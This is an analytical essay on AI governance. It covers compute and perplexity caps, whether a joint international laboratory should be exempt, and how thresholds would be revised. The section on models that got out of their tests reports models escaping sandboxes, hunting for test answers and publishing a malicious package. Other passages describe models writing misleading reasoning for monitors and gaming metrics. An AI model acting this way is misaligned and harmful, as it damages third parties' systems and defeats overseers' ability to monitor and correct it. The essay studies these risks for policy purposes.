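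Anthropic replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the company's own loss figures and called the measure an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it as a limit:

- It misses whatever capability a model gains from reinforcement learning.
- Developers can shift the number by changing how they set up training or format the evaluation.
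- A cap would push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to make progress.

There is strong evidence that a threshold based on loss can miss gains in capability. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.904 and 0.902, but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index of general capability. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. If governments had set a perplexity limit at GPT-4's level in 2023, they would have prevented little of what OpenAI achieved before 2026.

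There is one estimate of how much such a cap would slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared reasoning models with downloadable weights and found that capability at a given perplexity rose 52 per cent as fast as the overall capability of the best of these models, with a plausible range of 35 to 75 per cent. On this estimate, a perplexity cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that the result applies to the leading companies' closed models, and it may well overstate the slowdown, because developers would concentrate on the methods the cap left open.

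A developer could game a perplexity threshold by making a capable model score badly. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It assigns every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so for any test text with such a word, the product of the probabilities is zero and the perplexity is infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they would have to read the developer's code and data. A company might also switch to a training method that does not predict the next word, which could be an innovation or a way to avoid the limit.

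Perplexity can mislead even when nobody is dishonest. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that the more accurate model does not always have the lower, and so better, perplexity, because the measure also depends on confidence. Suppose two models answer ten questions, each with two possible answers. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 51 per cent on every question gets all ten right and has a perplexity of 1.96. A model that gives the right answer 99 per cent on nine questions and 40 per cent on the tenth gets one wrong, but its perplexity is 1.11.

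Larsen and colleagues would still welcome a perplexity limit, since a neutral body could build a shared test and amend the standard when companies found ways around it. They would prefer to combine it with limits on other kinds of progress. Kaplan also wants several measures, including how well models can evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. An imperfect number that they revise every few months may be good enough for companies trying to coordinate. A treaty would need a measure that is harder to dispute, because a state accused of a violation could argue about which text the tester chose, how the tester divided it into words, and the training method.

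### The kind of research

Scher and colleagues would restrict certain research as well as large training runs. Their treaty would ban research that advances towards superintelligence, including research on better algorithms, and research that would make the treaty harder to verify, however much compute it uses. Forethought would allow only the joint laboratory to do large runs aimed at automating AI research.

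This kind of rule can apply earlier than any of the others, since the research comes before the model. It also directly addresses the discoveries that make a fixed compute threshold obsolete. But a few people with a whiteboard and a modest number of chips can do some of this research. Scher and colleagues would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers, which are much less certain than counting chips.

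The purpose of research is also hard to establish. A method that halves the cost of training a medical model will usually halve the cost of training a general one, and companies already use AI to write most kinds of software, including the software that trains AI. A broad ban would cover much of ordinary computer science, and developers could evade a narrow one by describing their work differently. Restrictions on research could usefully supplement a compute threshold, but they probably could not replace it.

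### From 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

The proposals that set a specific threshold mostly state it in FLOP, because compute is the only one of these measures that inspectors can readily check in advance. If the chip assumed above rents for $3 an hour, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $400,000 and one of 10²⁷ FLOP about $400 million.

| Level | Proposed rule | Rough cost of one run | Compared with known models |
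|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Monitoring and approval start here (Scher and colleagues) | $4,000 | About where GPT-3's arithmetic improved |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban on larger runs (Miotti and Wasil; Scher and colleagues) | $400,000 | Below DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, both from 2025 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Ban on larger runs (Aguirre), or on those that would automate AI research (MacAskill) | $400 million | More than ten times most Claude models of 2026 |

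Miotti and Wasil proposed a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP in 2023. By outside estimates, GPT-4, the best model at the time, was trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 20 times the cap. A cap this low fits their demand for evidence of safety, which nobody could supply for a model like GPT-4.

Scher and colleagues chose the same limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, two years later and gave more explicit reasons. Nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous system, and setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, so they prefer to err on the low side. They also expect methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP would then be more capable than one trained with the same compute when they wrote. Several models near the frontier had used only slightly more compute than the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss-120B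 took about 5 × 10²⁴.

Such a cautious threshold makes enforcement harder. Scher and colleagues consider verification practical because frontier development needs thousands of expensive chips, but a hundred chips could finish a run at their own limit in two months, and eight could reach the monitoring level of 10²² in about a week. University departments would need approval for fairly ordinary experiments, and possible violators would far outnumber the few dozen organisations able to train a leading model. The treaty would therefore depend on finding and supervising even small groups of chips.

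MacAskill's training threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP has the advantage that only a handful of firms would need supervision, and everyone else could carry on as before. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute combines the same training limit with a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second on inference, which would restrict how fast a finished system could work.

Aguirre's inference cap is generous. Running a model takes roughly two operations per active weight for each token, so a model with 10¹² active weights could in theory produce 50 million tokens a second within the limit. That is enough for a million copies to each write much faster than a person. The cap would still stop a developer from using an entire fleet of data centres for a single project.

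Training runs in 2026 have been smaller than many people assumed. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released during the year, including some that advanced the frontier, had each used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and in many cases far less, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The disclosure covers only one company and most of its models, so the largest runs of the year may have been bigger. The estimate for Beam, about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP counting both stages, is in the same range.

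Many models already in use were therefore trained with more compute than a cap of 10²⁴ would allow. Scher and colleagues would ban new training above the cap but let existing models keep running. In a two-tier regime with that rule, the lower tier's best systems would be old models that their owners could not lawfully replace. Until training methods improved enough to match those models under the cap, a capped developer's best system would depend on what it had trained before the treaty and hardly at all on the threshold.

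At 10²⁷ FLOP, the cap would initially constrain few developers, if any. Anthropic could train a model with more than ten times the compute of most of its 2026 releases and remain in the lower tier. MacAskill's version is looser, since it exempts larger runs for other purposes. Under either version, a company could lawfully use 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model designed to automate AI research. This is less of a problem for MacAskill, who mainly wants the joint laboratory to be far ahead, than for anyone who wants to keep dangerous systems out of the lower tier. To keep new models below the level of the best current ones, governments would have to set the threshold below 10²⁶ FLOP, perhaps well below.

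## Whether any laboratory should be exempt from the cap

Wherever governments set the threshold, a two-tier regime lets one laboratory do something that everyone else may not do because it is too dangerous. The forum commenter who noticed that Miotti's 2023 draft treaty left out MAGIC thought an exemption would have been a serious mistake. The commenter's argument has four steps:

1. The reason for a cap is that nobody knows how to build more capable systems safely.
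2. Companies, armies and international laboratories all share that ignorance, and a system that escapes human control is equally dangerous whoever built it.
3. If the threshold is high enough that systems above it might be dangerous, the joint laboratory should not cross it either.
4. If the threshold is low enough that systems above it are certainly safe, countries will want to cross it for their own important projects.

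On this view, no threshold can justify an exemption. The commenter also thinks that people would accept a limit that applied to everyone, even if it meant giving up a cure for cancer, but would not accept being told to leave a dangerous technology to a more responsible group.

The draft treaty may still leave room for an exemption. Under Article VI of *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the parties would negotiate to create an agency that researches very powerful AI to learn how to control it. The agency could lift the cap once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The article leaves open whether the agency could exceed the cap to gather that evidence.

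### What the cap is for

Not knowing how to control advanced AI is only one reason for a cap. The preamble to Miotti's treaty also mentions human misuse, and that risk depends heavily on who has the system. A model that can design a pathogen is much less likely to cause an epidemic if it is kept in one guarded building than if it is sold to the public. Governments confine research on the deadliest viruses to a few high-containment laboratories for much the same reason. MacAskill's purpose is to give one project enough of a lead to pause when it needs to. Neither of these reasons depends on crossing the threshold being equally dangerous whoever does it.

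The dilemma therefore applies mainly to loss of control, and even there it leaves out thresholds that carry only a modest risk. Suppose that ten developers work above the threshold and each has a 2 per cent chance per year of losing control of a system. If their failures are independent, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. With a single developer it is 2 per cent. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why someone might exempt one laboratory without believing it to be safe.

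The calculation depends heavily on the second step. If all ten developers rely on the same flawed method, they will tend to fail together, and closing nine of them will achieve little. The case for a single laboratory is strong only if failures vary from one developer to another, or if that laboratory would be much more careful than the ten.

### Whether the builder matters

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of losing control of a model depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they are willing or obliged to hold it back. He therefore rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei runs Anthropic and has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it is hard to believe that none of these factors makes a difference.

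A laboratory without rivals might do better on all of them. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* that two racing countries would each have a reason to spend less on alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, whereas a joint laboratory could be more responsible. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2040*, compares safety measures to seat belts and airbags. Safety features make a car cost more, and they may make an AI system take longer to build. Kokotajlo thinks it is probably impossible to build an aligned superintelligence at maximum speed.

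The lack of rivals would help only if the laboratory used the extra time for safety, and governments can set up a single project in order to race. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a 2024 report by a US government commission on China, which called for a programme like the Manhattan Project "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Forethought notes that a government that centralised development to beat China might find it politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. A laboratory that included China would largely avoid this problem, but MacAskill's coalition would start without China.

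The value of extra time also depends on what researchers can do with it. Marks, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic, says there is still no reliable way to align AI systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Fortune, 2026). A laboratory with more time could apply more of these methods and test the results for longer. But Kokotajlo warns that some failures could stay hidden until it is too late to correct them, because a capable model with the wrong goals might understand its situation and behave well until it no longer needed to. Years of good test results would then not show that the model was safe. Extra time would make the joint laboratory much safer if its researchers could learn to detect that kind of concealment, and perhaps only slightly safer if they could not.

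### Models that got out of their tests

In 2026 some of the world's best-funded developers failed to contain their own models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July that several models had broken out of an isolated test environment. One model used previously unknown software flaws to escape, then hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to its test.

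Anthropic searched its own records and found four incidents. In September, it published a detailed assessment of three and a preliminary view of the fourth. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner, in which the models had to retrieve a secret piece of information from a fictional target. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but the environment was misconfigured and they did have access.

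In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a real security company's database. It kept writing in its reasoning that all this was a simulation. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from various points in the record and made it clearer that the environment was real. The model acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

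Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, identified its target as a real company but treated attacking it as permitted. A third, an unreleased research model, stopped when it identified the systems as real. That may have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

Anthropic believes that none of these incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. MAGIC's computers would have no internet connection, so a more careful builder would have been safer in this respect. But the cause was an ordinary mistake by people setting up a test, and an international laboratory, which would also have contractors and deadlines, could make the same mistake. Anthropic's checks before release had also given no warning of misalignment this severe.

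More time and money might not solve monitoring problems so easily. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors would have caught the incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, but one system that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the harm as simulated. A physically isolated laboratory would still rely on people and software to judge what its models were doing, and a more capable model could be more persuasive.

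None of the four incidents was an attempt to escape human control. The models kept to their assigned tasks, did not work together and did not hide what they had done. They were running without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its products. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. Anthropic is cautious about this improvement because the newer models did harm only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true.

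The UK's AI Security Institute, a public body without commercial rivals, also had trouble. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models in its own tests, including attempts to create fake identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, so isolation had not failed. The incidents suggest that public ownership alone does little to prevent such actions.

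By November the concern had spread to unreleased models. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) drew on more than two dozen sources, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Some of these models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the monitors. The sources are anonymous and disagree about the remedy. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want companies to stop training new models.

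Staff at both companies have debated keeping future frontier models for internal use only, which would put a company in much the same position as a joint laboratory. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Not releasing a model prevents customers from misusing it, but the people who build it are still at risk if it is hard to control. A joint laboratory would hire many of the same researchers and use the same methods, so at first it would probably contain its strongest models no better than these companies do. Nobody knows whether it could do much better after five years without competitors, because no laboratory has had that opportunity.

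### Crossing the threshold without scaling up

MAGIC's researchers would start by rebuilding existing capabilities in a form they could understand, so exempting MAGIC would not mean training the largest possible model. This is a good answer to the objection that any system above the threshold is too dangerous for MAGIC to build. GPT-4 was well above the proposed cap and has been in public use since 2023 without a catastrophe, so rebuilding something like it in a secure laboratory seems fairly low-risk.

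It does invite the commenter's other objection, that if models at that level are safe, there is no reason to ban companies from training them. A cap can include a safety margin, as the cautious limit of 10²⁴ FLOP does. Governments could then let one laboratory train models within that margin, because its supervisors could check each step, while excluding fifty developers whom nobody could watch as closely.

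Exempting a laboratory from the cap works only if somebody can make it stop. MAGIC is supposed to wait if it cannot prove its models safe, but after several years and many billions of dollars, its staff and sponsors would be under pressure to accept the evidence as sufficient. The agency in Miotti's treaty would judge its own evidence. A separate body would be a better judge, preferably one whose members would gain nothing from finding the models safe.

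### Learning from stronger systems

A better reason for an exemption is that researchers may need powerful systems to learn how to control them. The 2026 incidents offer some support for this. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. It discovered by accident how its models behaved in that situation, and then learned a good deal from the records. Less capable models would probably not have got far enough to reveal the problem.

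Stronger systems could also do some of the alignment research. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Plan A would use independently trained AIs to monitor one another, then redesign training to produce honest systems at the level of top human experts. Vast numbers of these systems would do alignment research. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but finds it plausible that a billion trustworthy AI researchers could do it in a few years.

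Scher and colleagues think it would be irresponsible to rely on this. Early systems may be too weak to solve the problem quickly, and stronger ones are more dangerous to create. The early systems would also have to be aligned already, or controllable enough to do useful work despite being misaligned. The hardest problems may appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a mistake.

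The exemption is worthwhile, then, only if some systems are strong enough to teach researchers something new but weak enough to study without causing a disaster. Such systems probably exist, since the companies already have models that surprise them and have not caused a disaster. But this weakens the case for building more of them soon, because if existing models still behave in ways that nobody can explain, a joint laboratory could spend years studying them before it had to train anything larger. The dilemma is therefore a strong objection to letting the laboratory scale up at once, but a much weaker one to an exemption that starts with existing models and requires outside approval to go further.

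### No exemption

The treaty by Scher and colleagues applies its training ban to everyone. They say that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". They report that many experts put the chance that AI will cause human extinction at around 10 per cent. They consider this far too high and want development to stop until the alignment problem is solved, which could take decades. People could still use existing models and build AI for specific purposes such as self-driving cars.

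Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under a halt the world would forgo useful capabilities, the United States would give up its lead, and governments could abuse the powers needed to track chips and researchers. A halt also has to last, and they accept that world leaders might one day have to choose between letting a secret project reach superintelligence first and abandoning the treaty to build superintelligence themselves.

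Their position is closer to MAGIC's than it first appears. The conditions they suggest for lifting the restrictions include years of success in alignment research, broad agreement that its methods work, and a cautious, globally monitored development project. They might therefore accept something like a joint laboratory at the end of the halt, whereas Hausenloy and colleagues want one at the beginning. However, waiting would force researchers to build their record of success without new, more capable models, and methods that work on today's models might fail on later ones.

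### One project or several

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* compares a single project for the United States and allied countries with several separate ones. A merger would end most racing among Western companies, although teams within the project might still compete. Its effect on the race with China is unclear. Pooling the West's computers could lengthen the American lead, but China might centralise its own work in response, and bureaucracy could slow the merged project.

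The effect on security is uncertain too. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more money to protect them, but it would also be a more attractive target, and attackers might start earlier. Competition has some safety advantages, since rival companies examine one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and have the expertise and motive to expose malpractice. A single project would lose that scrutiny, making it easier for someone inside to build a secret loyalty into its models undetected.

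Forethought tentatively concludes that centralisation does more harm than good. This depends partly on its estimate that the chance of catastrophe from misalignment is below 10 per cent, and Forethought says that a higher estimate could change its answer. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in loss of control might reasonably accept a dangerous concentration of power to prevent that.

An international laboratory that included China would not provoke a Chinese rival, and shared ownership would make it harder for one government to seize control. But a global cap would leave no competitor with models good enough to check the laboratory's work. Forethought suggests that a central project do only the initial training and safety testing, then give many companies access to models slightly behind its best, which they could adapt and sell. This compromise would also suit an international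 laboratory. Capped developers would have more to sell, but they would depend on the laboratory for it.

### Many companies advancing together

Plan A, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, does not reserve the frontier for a single developer. The United States and China make a deal in 2029, progress continues more slowly, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Developers publish nearly everything about how they train their models, though customers' conversations remain private. Dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Each country regulates its own companies, and other countries can verify what it is doing.

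The main argument against a monopoly is that it concentrates power. Even if a leading company aligned its superintelligence, a tiny group of people, or one person, could control the only such systems in the world for several months and might be able to take over. Kokotajlo notes that superintelligence would be very useful to a president who wants to become a dictator at home, while nuclear weapons are of little use for that. He also objects to any large gap between what the public knows about AI and what a government project or group of companies knows. A joint laboratory owned by several governments might avoid the worst case, but a secretive one like MAGIC would create that gap.

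Plan A accepts that all developers are ignorant of the same things and treats this as a reason to share research. Safety researchers everywhere could examine the leading methods, and outsiders could see which values a company was training into its models. No developer would be exempt, because the limit would rise for all of them together. The drawback is that many organisations, including the least careful one allowed to catch up, would have to handle dangerous systems competently. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even with Plan A. Plan A estimates only a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it, or something like it, will be adopted.

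Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* argues that slow progress could also make a breakdown of the deal more dangerous. Companies would keep accumulating chips while the deal held back improvements in software. By 2033 the world would have about 100 times as much computing power as in 2030. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, a rapid cycle of AI improving AI, about five times faster. Forethought uses this estimate to calculate that an explosion starting in 2033 would be 25 times faster than one starting in 2030, so a process that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. Many more companies and countries would also be able to start one.

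Under Plan A, the safeguard is that each side could destroy the other's new computers. The United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because it would lose its own data centres and much of its economy in return. Forethought leans towards limiting the growth of computing power instead and letting software improve slowly.

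If a two-tier regime limits only the size of training runs, capped developers can keep buying chips to serve their customers, and those chips would be available for much larger runs if the treaty collapsed. Confining frontier work to one exempt laboratory would reduce the number of places where such work could go wrong, but it would not reduce the stock of chips unless the treaty also limited them.

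## How the threshold is raised or lowered

As methods improve, developers can build more capable systems with the same number of FLOP, so governments have to lower the threshold just to keep the same systems out of reach. A cut can therefore leave capped developers able to build systems as capable as before. Governments can also move the threshold because they want capped developers to have more or less capable systems. Both kinds of adjustment appear as a change in the number of FLOP, so they are easy to confuse.

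Suppose that the threshold is 10²⁵ FLOP and that everyone's methods become four times as efficient. Governments could respond in several ways:

| New threshold | Ceiling, in base-year FLOP | Effect on capped developers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ (unchanged) | 4 × 10²⁵ | They may build much more capable systems |
| 5 × 10²⁴ | 2 × 10²⁵ | They may build somewhat more capable systems |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | No change |
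| 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | They may build only less capable systems |

The threshold falls in three of these cases, but the regime becomes stricter in only one. Doing nothing loosens the regime most, so a government that wants looser rules may only have to prevent a decision.

### Who decides

Hausenloy and colleagues would lower MAGIC's threshold as algorithms improve, but they also want safety research to keep the permitted level of capability as high as possible, so their plan seems to allow the threshold to move in either direction. It has no timetable or voting rule. According to Scholefield and colleagues, the parties to the treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold. The compute researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler think a review may be necessary "every couple of months". If methods became three times as efficient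 in a year, the effective ceiling would triple between annual meetings but rise by only about 20 per cent between meetings two months apart.

In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Anthony Aguirre proposes that an international agency adjust the limit. The agency could lower it to compensate for better algorithms, or raise it if that was safe, "at say the level of provable safety guarantees". It would agree the limits with the member countries, and they would have legal force there. Aguirre's cap exempts no laboratory, so the agency would have no models of its own to protect from competition.

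### The vote in Intelsat for AGI

A note in Forethought's draft treaty leaves it "up to Intelsat for AGI" to change the threshold of 10²⁷ FLOP as people learn more about AI and as algorithms improve. The United States, with 52 per cent of the vote, could change the threshold alone unless the change counts as a major decision, which needs two-thirds.

The draft's list of nine kinds of major decision includes treaty amendments and enforcement but not changes to the threshold. The note seems to let the organisation vary the threshold without amending the treaty, so on the more natural reading the United States could change it alone. A lawyer could still argue that changing it is a major decision, because the word "include" introduces the list, which may therefore be incomplete, and because changing a number in a treaty looks like an amendment.

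Raising the threshold needs no enforcement, because companies can just start larger training runs. An American government under pressure from its own AI companies could raise it alone, even if all eight other founders objected. Lowering it has to be enforced, and that takes a two-thirds vote. If every share carried a vote, the United States would need almost all of the 15 per cent held by the other founders, or help from countries outside that group.

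The draft also uses 10²⁷ FLOP to define which non-member countries are in good standing, but here no note allows the number to vary. If the project lowered its threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP, a non-member that trained a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would exceed the new limit but still meet the definition of good standing. Only an amendment would clearly close that gap.

Adding the threshold to the list of major decisions would only partly solve the problem. Approval of individual training runs is not on the list either, so the United States could leave the threshold unchanged and approve large American runs one by one, subject to the treaty's oversight. A two-thirds rule would also make compensating cuts harder to pass. The United States could block any cut, as could any group of other members with more than a third of the vote, and the ceiling would rise each time a cut was blocked.

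### Who gains from a low threshold

The joint laboratory gains from a low threshold because its customers have fewer alternatives and governments that depend on it have more reason to keep paying for it. Capped developers gain from a high threshold. In Miotti's version of MAGIC, the laboratory sets the threshold itself, and the obvious danger is that it will set it lower than safety requires.

Under Intelsat for AGI, the danger may instead be that the threshold stays too high. If lowering it moved $10 billion a year in profit from American companies to the project, the US government's 52 per cent share would be worth $5.2 billion, but American companies would lose $10 billion. The other eight founders would gain $1.5 billion between them and lose nothing. On financial grounds alone, the United States would probably want a higher threshold than its partners, and it would have the votes to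 get one. The project's contractor might have interests on both sides if it also sold its own models below the threshold.

It would be hard to prove that the laboratory was acting out of self-interest, because it would know more than anyone else about systems above the threshold. If it discovered a method that was ten times as efficient and kept it secret, no compensating cut to the threshold would be due, because capped developers could not build anything more capable than before. The laboratory could still argue that the method might leak, or that others would soon discover it, and ask for a tenfold cut in advance. Outsiders who were not allowed to see the method would struggle to tell whether this was sensible caution or an attempt to cripple its competitors.

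### Remedies and how they could fail

The simplest remedy is to give the decision to a separate scientific body. National and European law offer partial precedents. Scholefield and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act lets the EU AI Office revise the Act's threshold, while Biden's executive order gave the equivalent power to the Secretary of Commerce. Neither office sells AI models. But a scientific body would depend on the joint laboratory for much of its evidence, and could just repeat the laboratory's opinions.

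*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* proposes requiring staff at such a laboratory to report at regular intervals, when training compute passes certain levels, and when they detect worrying capabilities. It also proposes formal channels for dissent and protection for whistleblowers. If these reports went to the outside body, it could learn of results that the laboratory's managers would rather not publicise. MAGIC's secrecy rules would need an exception to allow this.

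An expert body also has to act quickly while leaving governments some control over the decision. The draft treaty for a worldwide halt would let the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council approved it, and the United States and China would each have a veto on that council. Either country could therefore make a compensating cut lapse, which would raise the ceiling again.

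Setting the threshold by formula would avoid repeated votes. Plan A uses a formula for a related purpose. Rodriguez and Cox describe countries limiting growth to one doubling a year through tradable compute permits. The threshold could similarly follow a fixed schedule, which would be difficult to manipulate but could be wrong. If the schedule cut the threshold threefold in a year when methods improved tenfold, the ceiling on effective compute would more than triple.

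The formula could instead use measured progress, but then people would argue over the measurements. If methods had become twice as efficient and a panel reported a fourfold improvement, the threshold would fall to a quarter of its previous level. The ceiling would halve without anyone having voted for stricter rules. Capped developers would want the panel to underestimate progress, and might hide their best methods.

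Expiry dates would force governments to reconsider the threshold, but their effect depends heavily on what happens if governments cannot agree on a new one. If the cap ends, states that dislike it need only wait. If the old threshold stays in force, national developers can build increasingly capable systems under it. A treaty could instead suspend the joint laboratory's exemption until members agreed on a new number. This would give the laboratory's owners a reason to compromise, but it would also let a single state shut the laboratory down by refusing to agree.

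A supermajority requirement protects members against one powerful state, but it also makes the threshold harder to lower when it needs to fall. Separate rules for raising and lowering it would probably work better. A scientific body could lower the threshold to compensate for improved methods, and its cuts would stand unless two-thirds of the members voted to overturn them. Raising the threshold would need two-thirds in favour. Rival states would still have to accept the body's estimate of how fast methods were improving.

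### What would justify a rise

Nobody can currently provide the guarantees Aguirre has in mind. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a test can change the result considerably, and testers cannot foresee every way a model might cause harm.

Tests can provide weaker evidence. Scholefield and colleagues summarise Righetti's argument that a model that answers biology questions well cannot necessarily help a novice make a weapon. A model that answers them badly is probably safe in that respect, provided it is not hiding what it can do. Righetti suggests more realistic experiments, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could create a biological weapon. The purpose would be to find evidence strong enough to justify stopping development, but a trial in which the model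 gave people no real help could also support raising the threshold.

A two-tier regime has an advantage here because the joint laboratory can build models at a proposed new level before anyone else is allowed to. It could train several and study them for a year. However, a safe model from a careful laboratory is weak evidence of what a careless company would build with the same compute. A higher threshold would permit every model up to the new limit, including one trained to attack computer networks, so the laboratory would need to build the most dangerous model it could within that limit and show that the world could tolerate it. Outside scientists should be able to repeat the work, since the laboratory would lose business if the threshold rose.

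Somebody would still have to decide how much evidence was enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, discusses a similar power for governments to block individual models. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable given the current state of risk assessment, but prefers them to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work.

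A very demanding standard might keep the ceiling low long after raising it became safe. *Live disagreements with people around me* (Katja Grace, 2026) considers the similar worry that a halt to AI development would never end. Grace thinks this unlikely because people would not forget something so valuable, and argues that regulating too little would be far worse than regulating too much. Unlike a halt, a two-tier regime has a laboratory that profits from the restriction and might lobby to keep it. But if governments merely neglect the threshold, the ceiling rises anyway as methods improve, and this unintended rise seems more likely than a ceiling that stays low too long.

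### Models above a lowered threshold

Some models that were lawful when trained will have used more compute than a later threshold allows. This is mostly harmless if governments lowered the threshold only to compensate for better methods. For example, a company might train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the threshold is 10²⁵. Methods then become four times as efficient, and the threshold falls to 2.5 × 10²⁴. The old model used more than three times the new limit, but there is no safety reason to withdraw it, because a competitor with the new methods can lawfully build a slightly better one.

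A company that used the new methods just before the cut could have trained a model that would have needed 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the base year, four times the intended ceiling. If existing models were exempt, its competitors could not lawfully match it, and every announced cut would start a rush to train before the deadline. Small, frequent cuts would reduce the incentive to rush.

Owners can also improve an old model by training it further with better methods. The draft treaty for a worldwide halt limits such training to 10²³ FLOP for models that predate it, a tenth of its limit for new models. This would prevent large modifications, but an owner could still add better tools or let the model reason longer.

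The problem is much more serious if governments lower the ceiling itself because existing models have turned out to be dangerous, since letting those models keep running would defeat the purpose. Governments could order the owners to delete the weights or hand them to the joint laboratory, presumably with compensation, but the chance to acquire competitors' models would give the laboratory another reason to favour lowering the ceiling. Governments could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. The halt treaty proposal counted between 50 and 100 models above its training limit in mid-2025, and accepted that people would go on using the many whose weights were public.

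Raising the threshold is hard to reverse. Governments can restore the old threshold in a day, but they may never recover all the models built in the meantime. They could reduce this risk by forbidding developers to publish the weights of any model trained under a new, higher threshold until that threshold had been in force for several years.

### A limit on pace

Some recent proposals would limit how quickly AI systems improve, rather than cap how capable they may become. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a certain level of capability.

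In November 2026 Amodei proposed that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable frontier model before using it to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Unlike OpenAI's evolving limits, this rule would not require a developer to have adequate safeguards before moving to the next level. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment.

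The wait would recur with each new model, so the total delay could exceed a single wait. But researchers would carry on with the previous model, which would be only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They note that Amodei had earlier hoped to gain "an extra year or two". Lifland estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay fully automated AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they are not independent.

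The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks development should stop and considers Anthropic's version hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude follow once models begin to improve their successors. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

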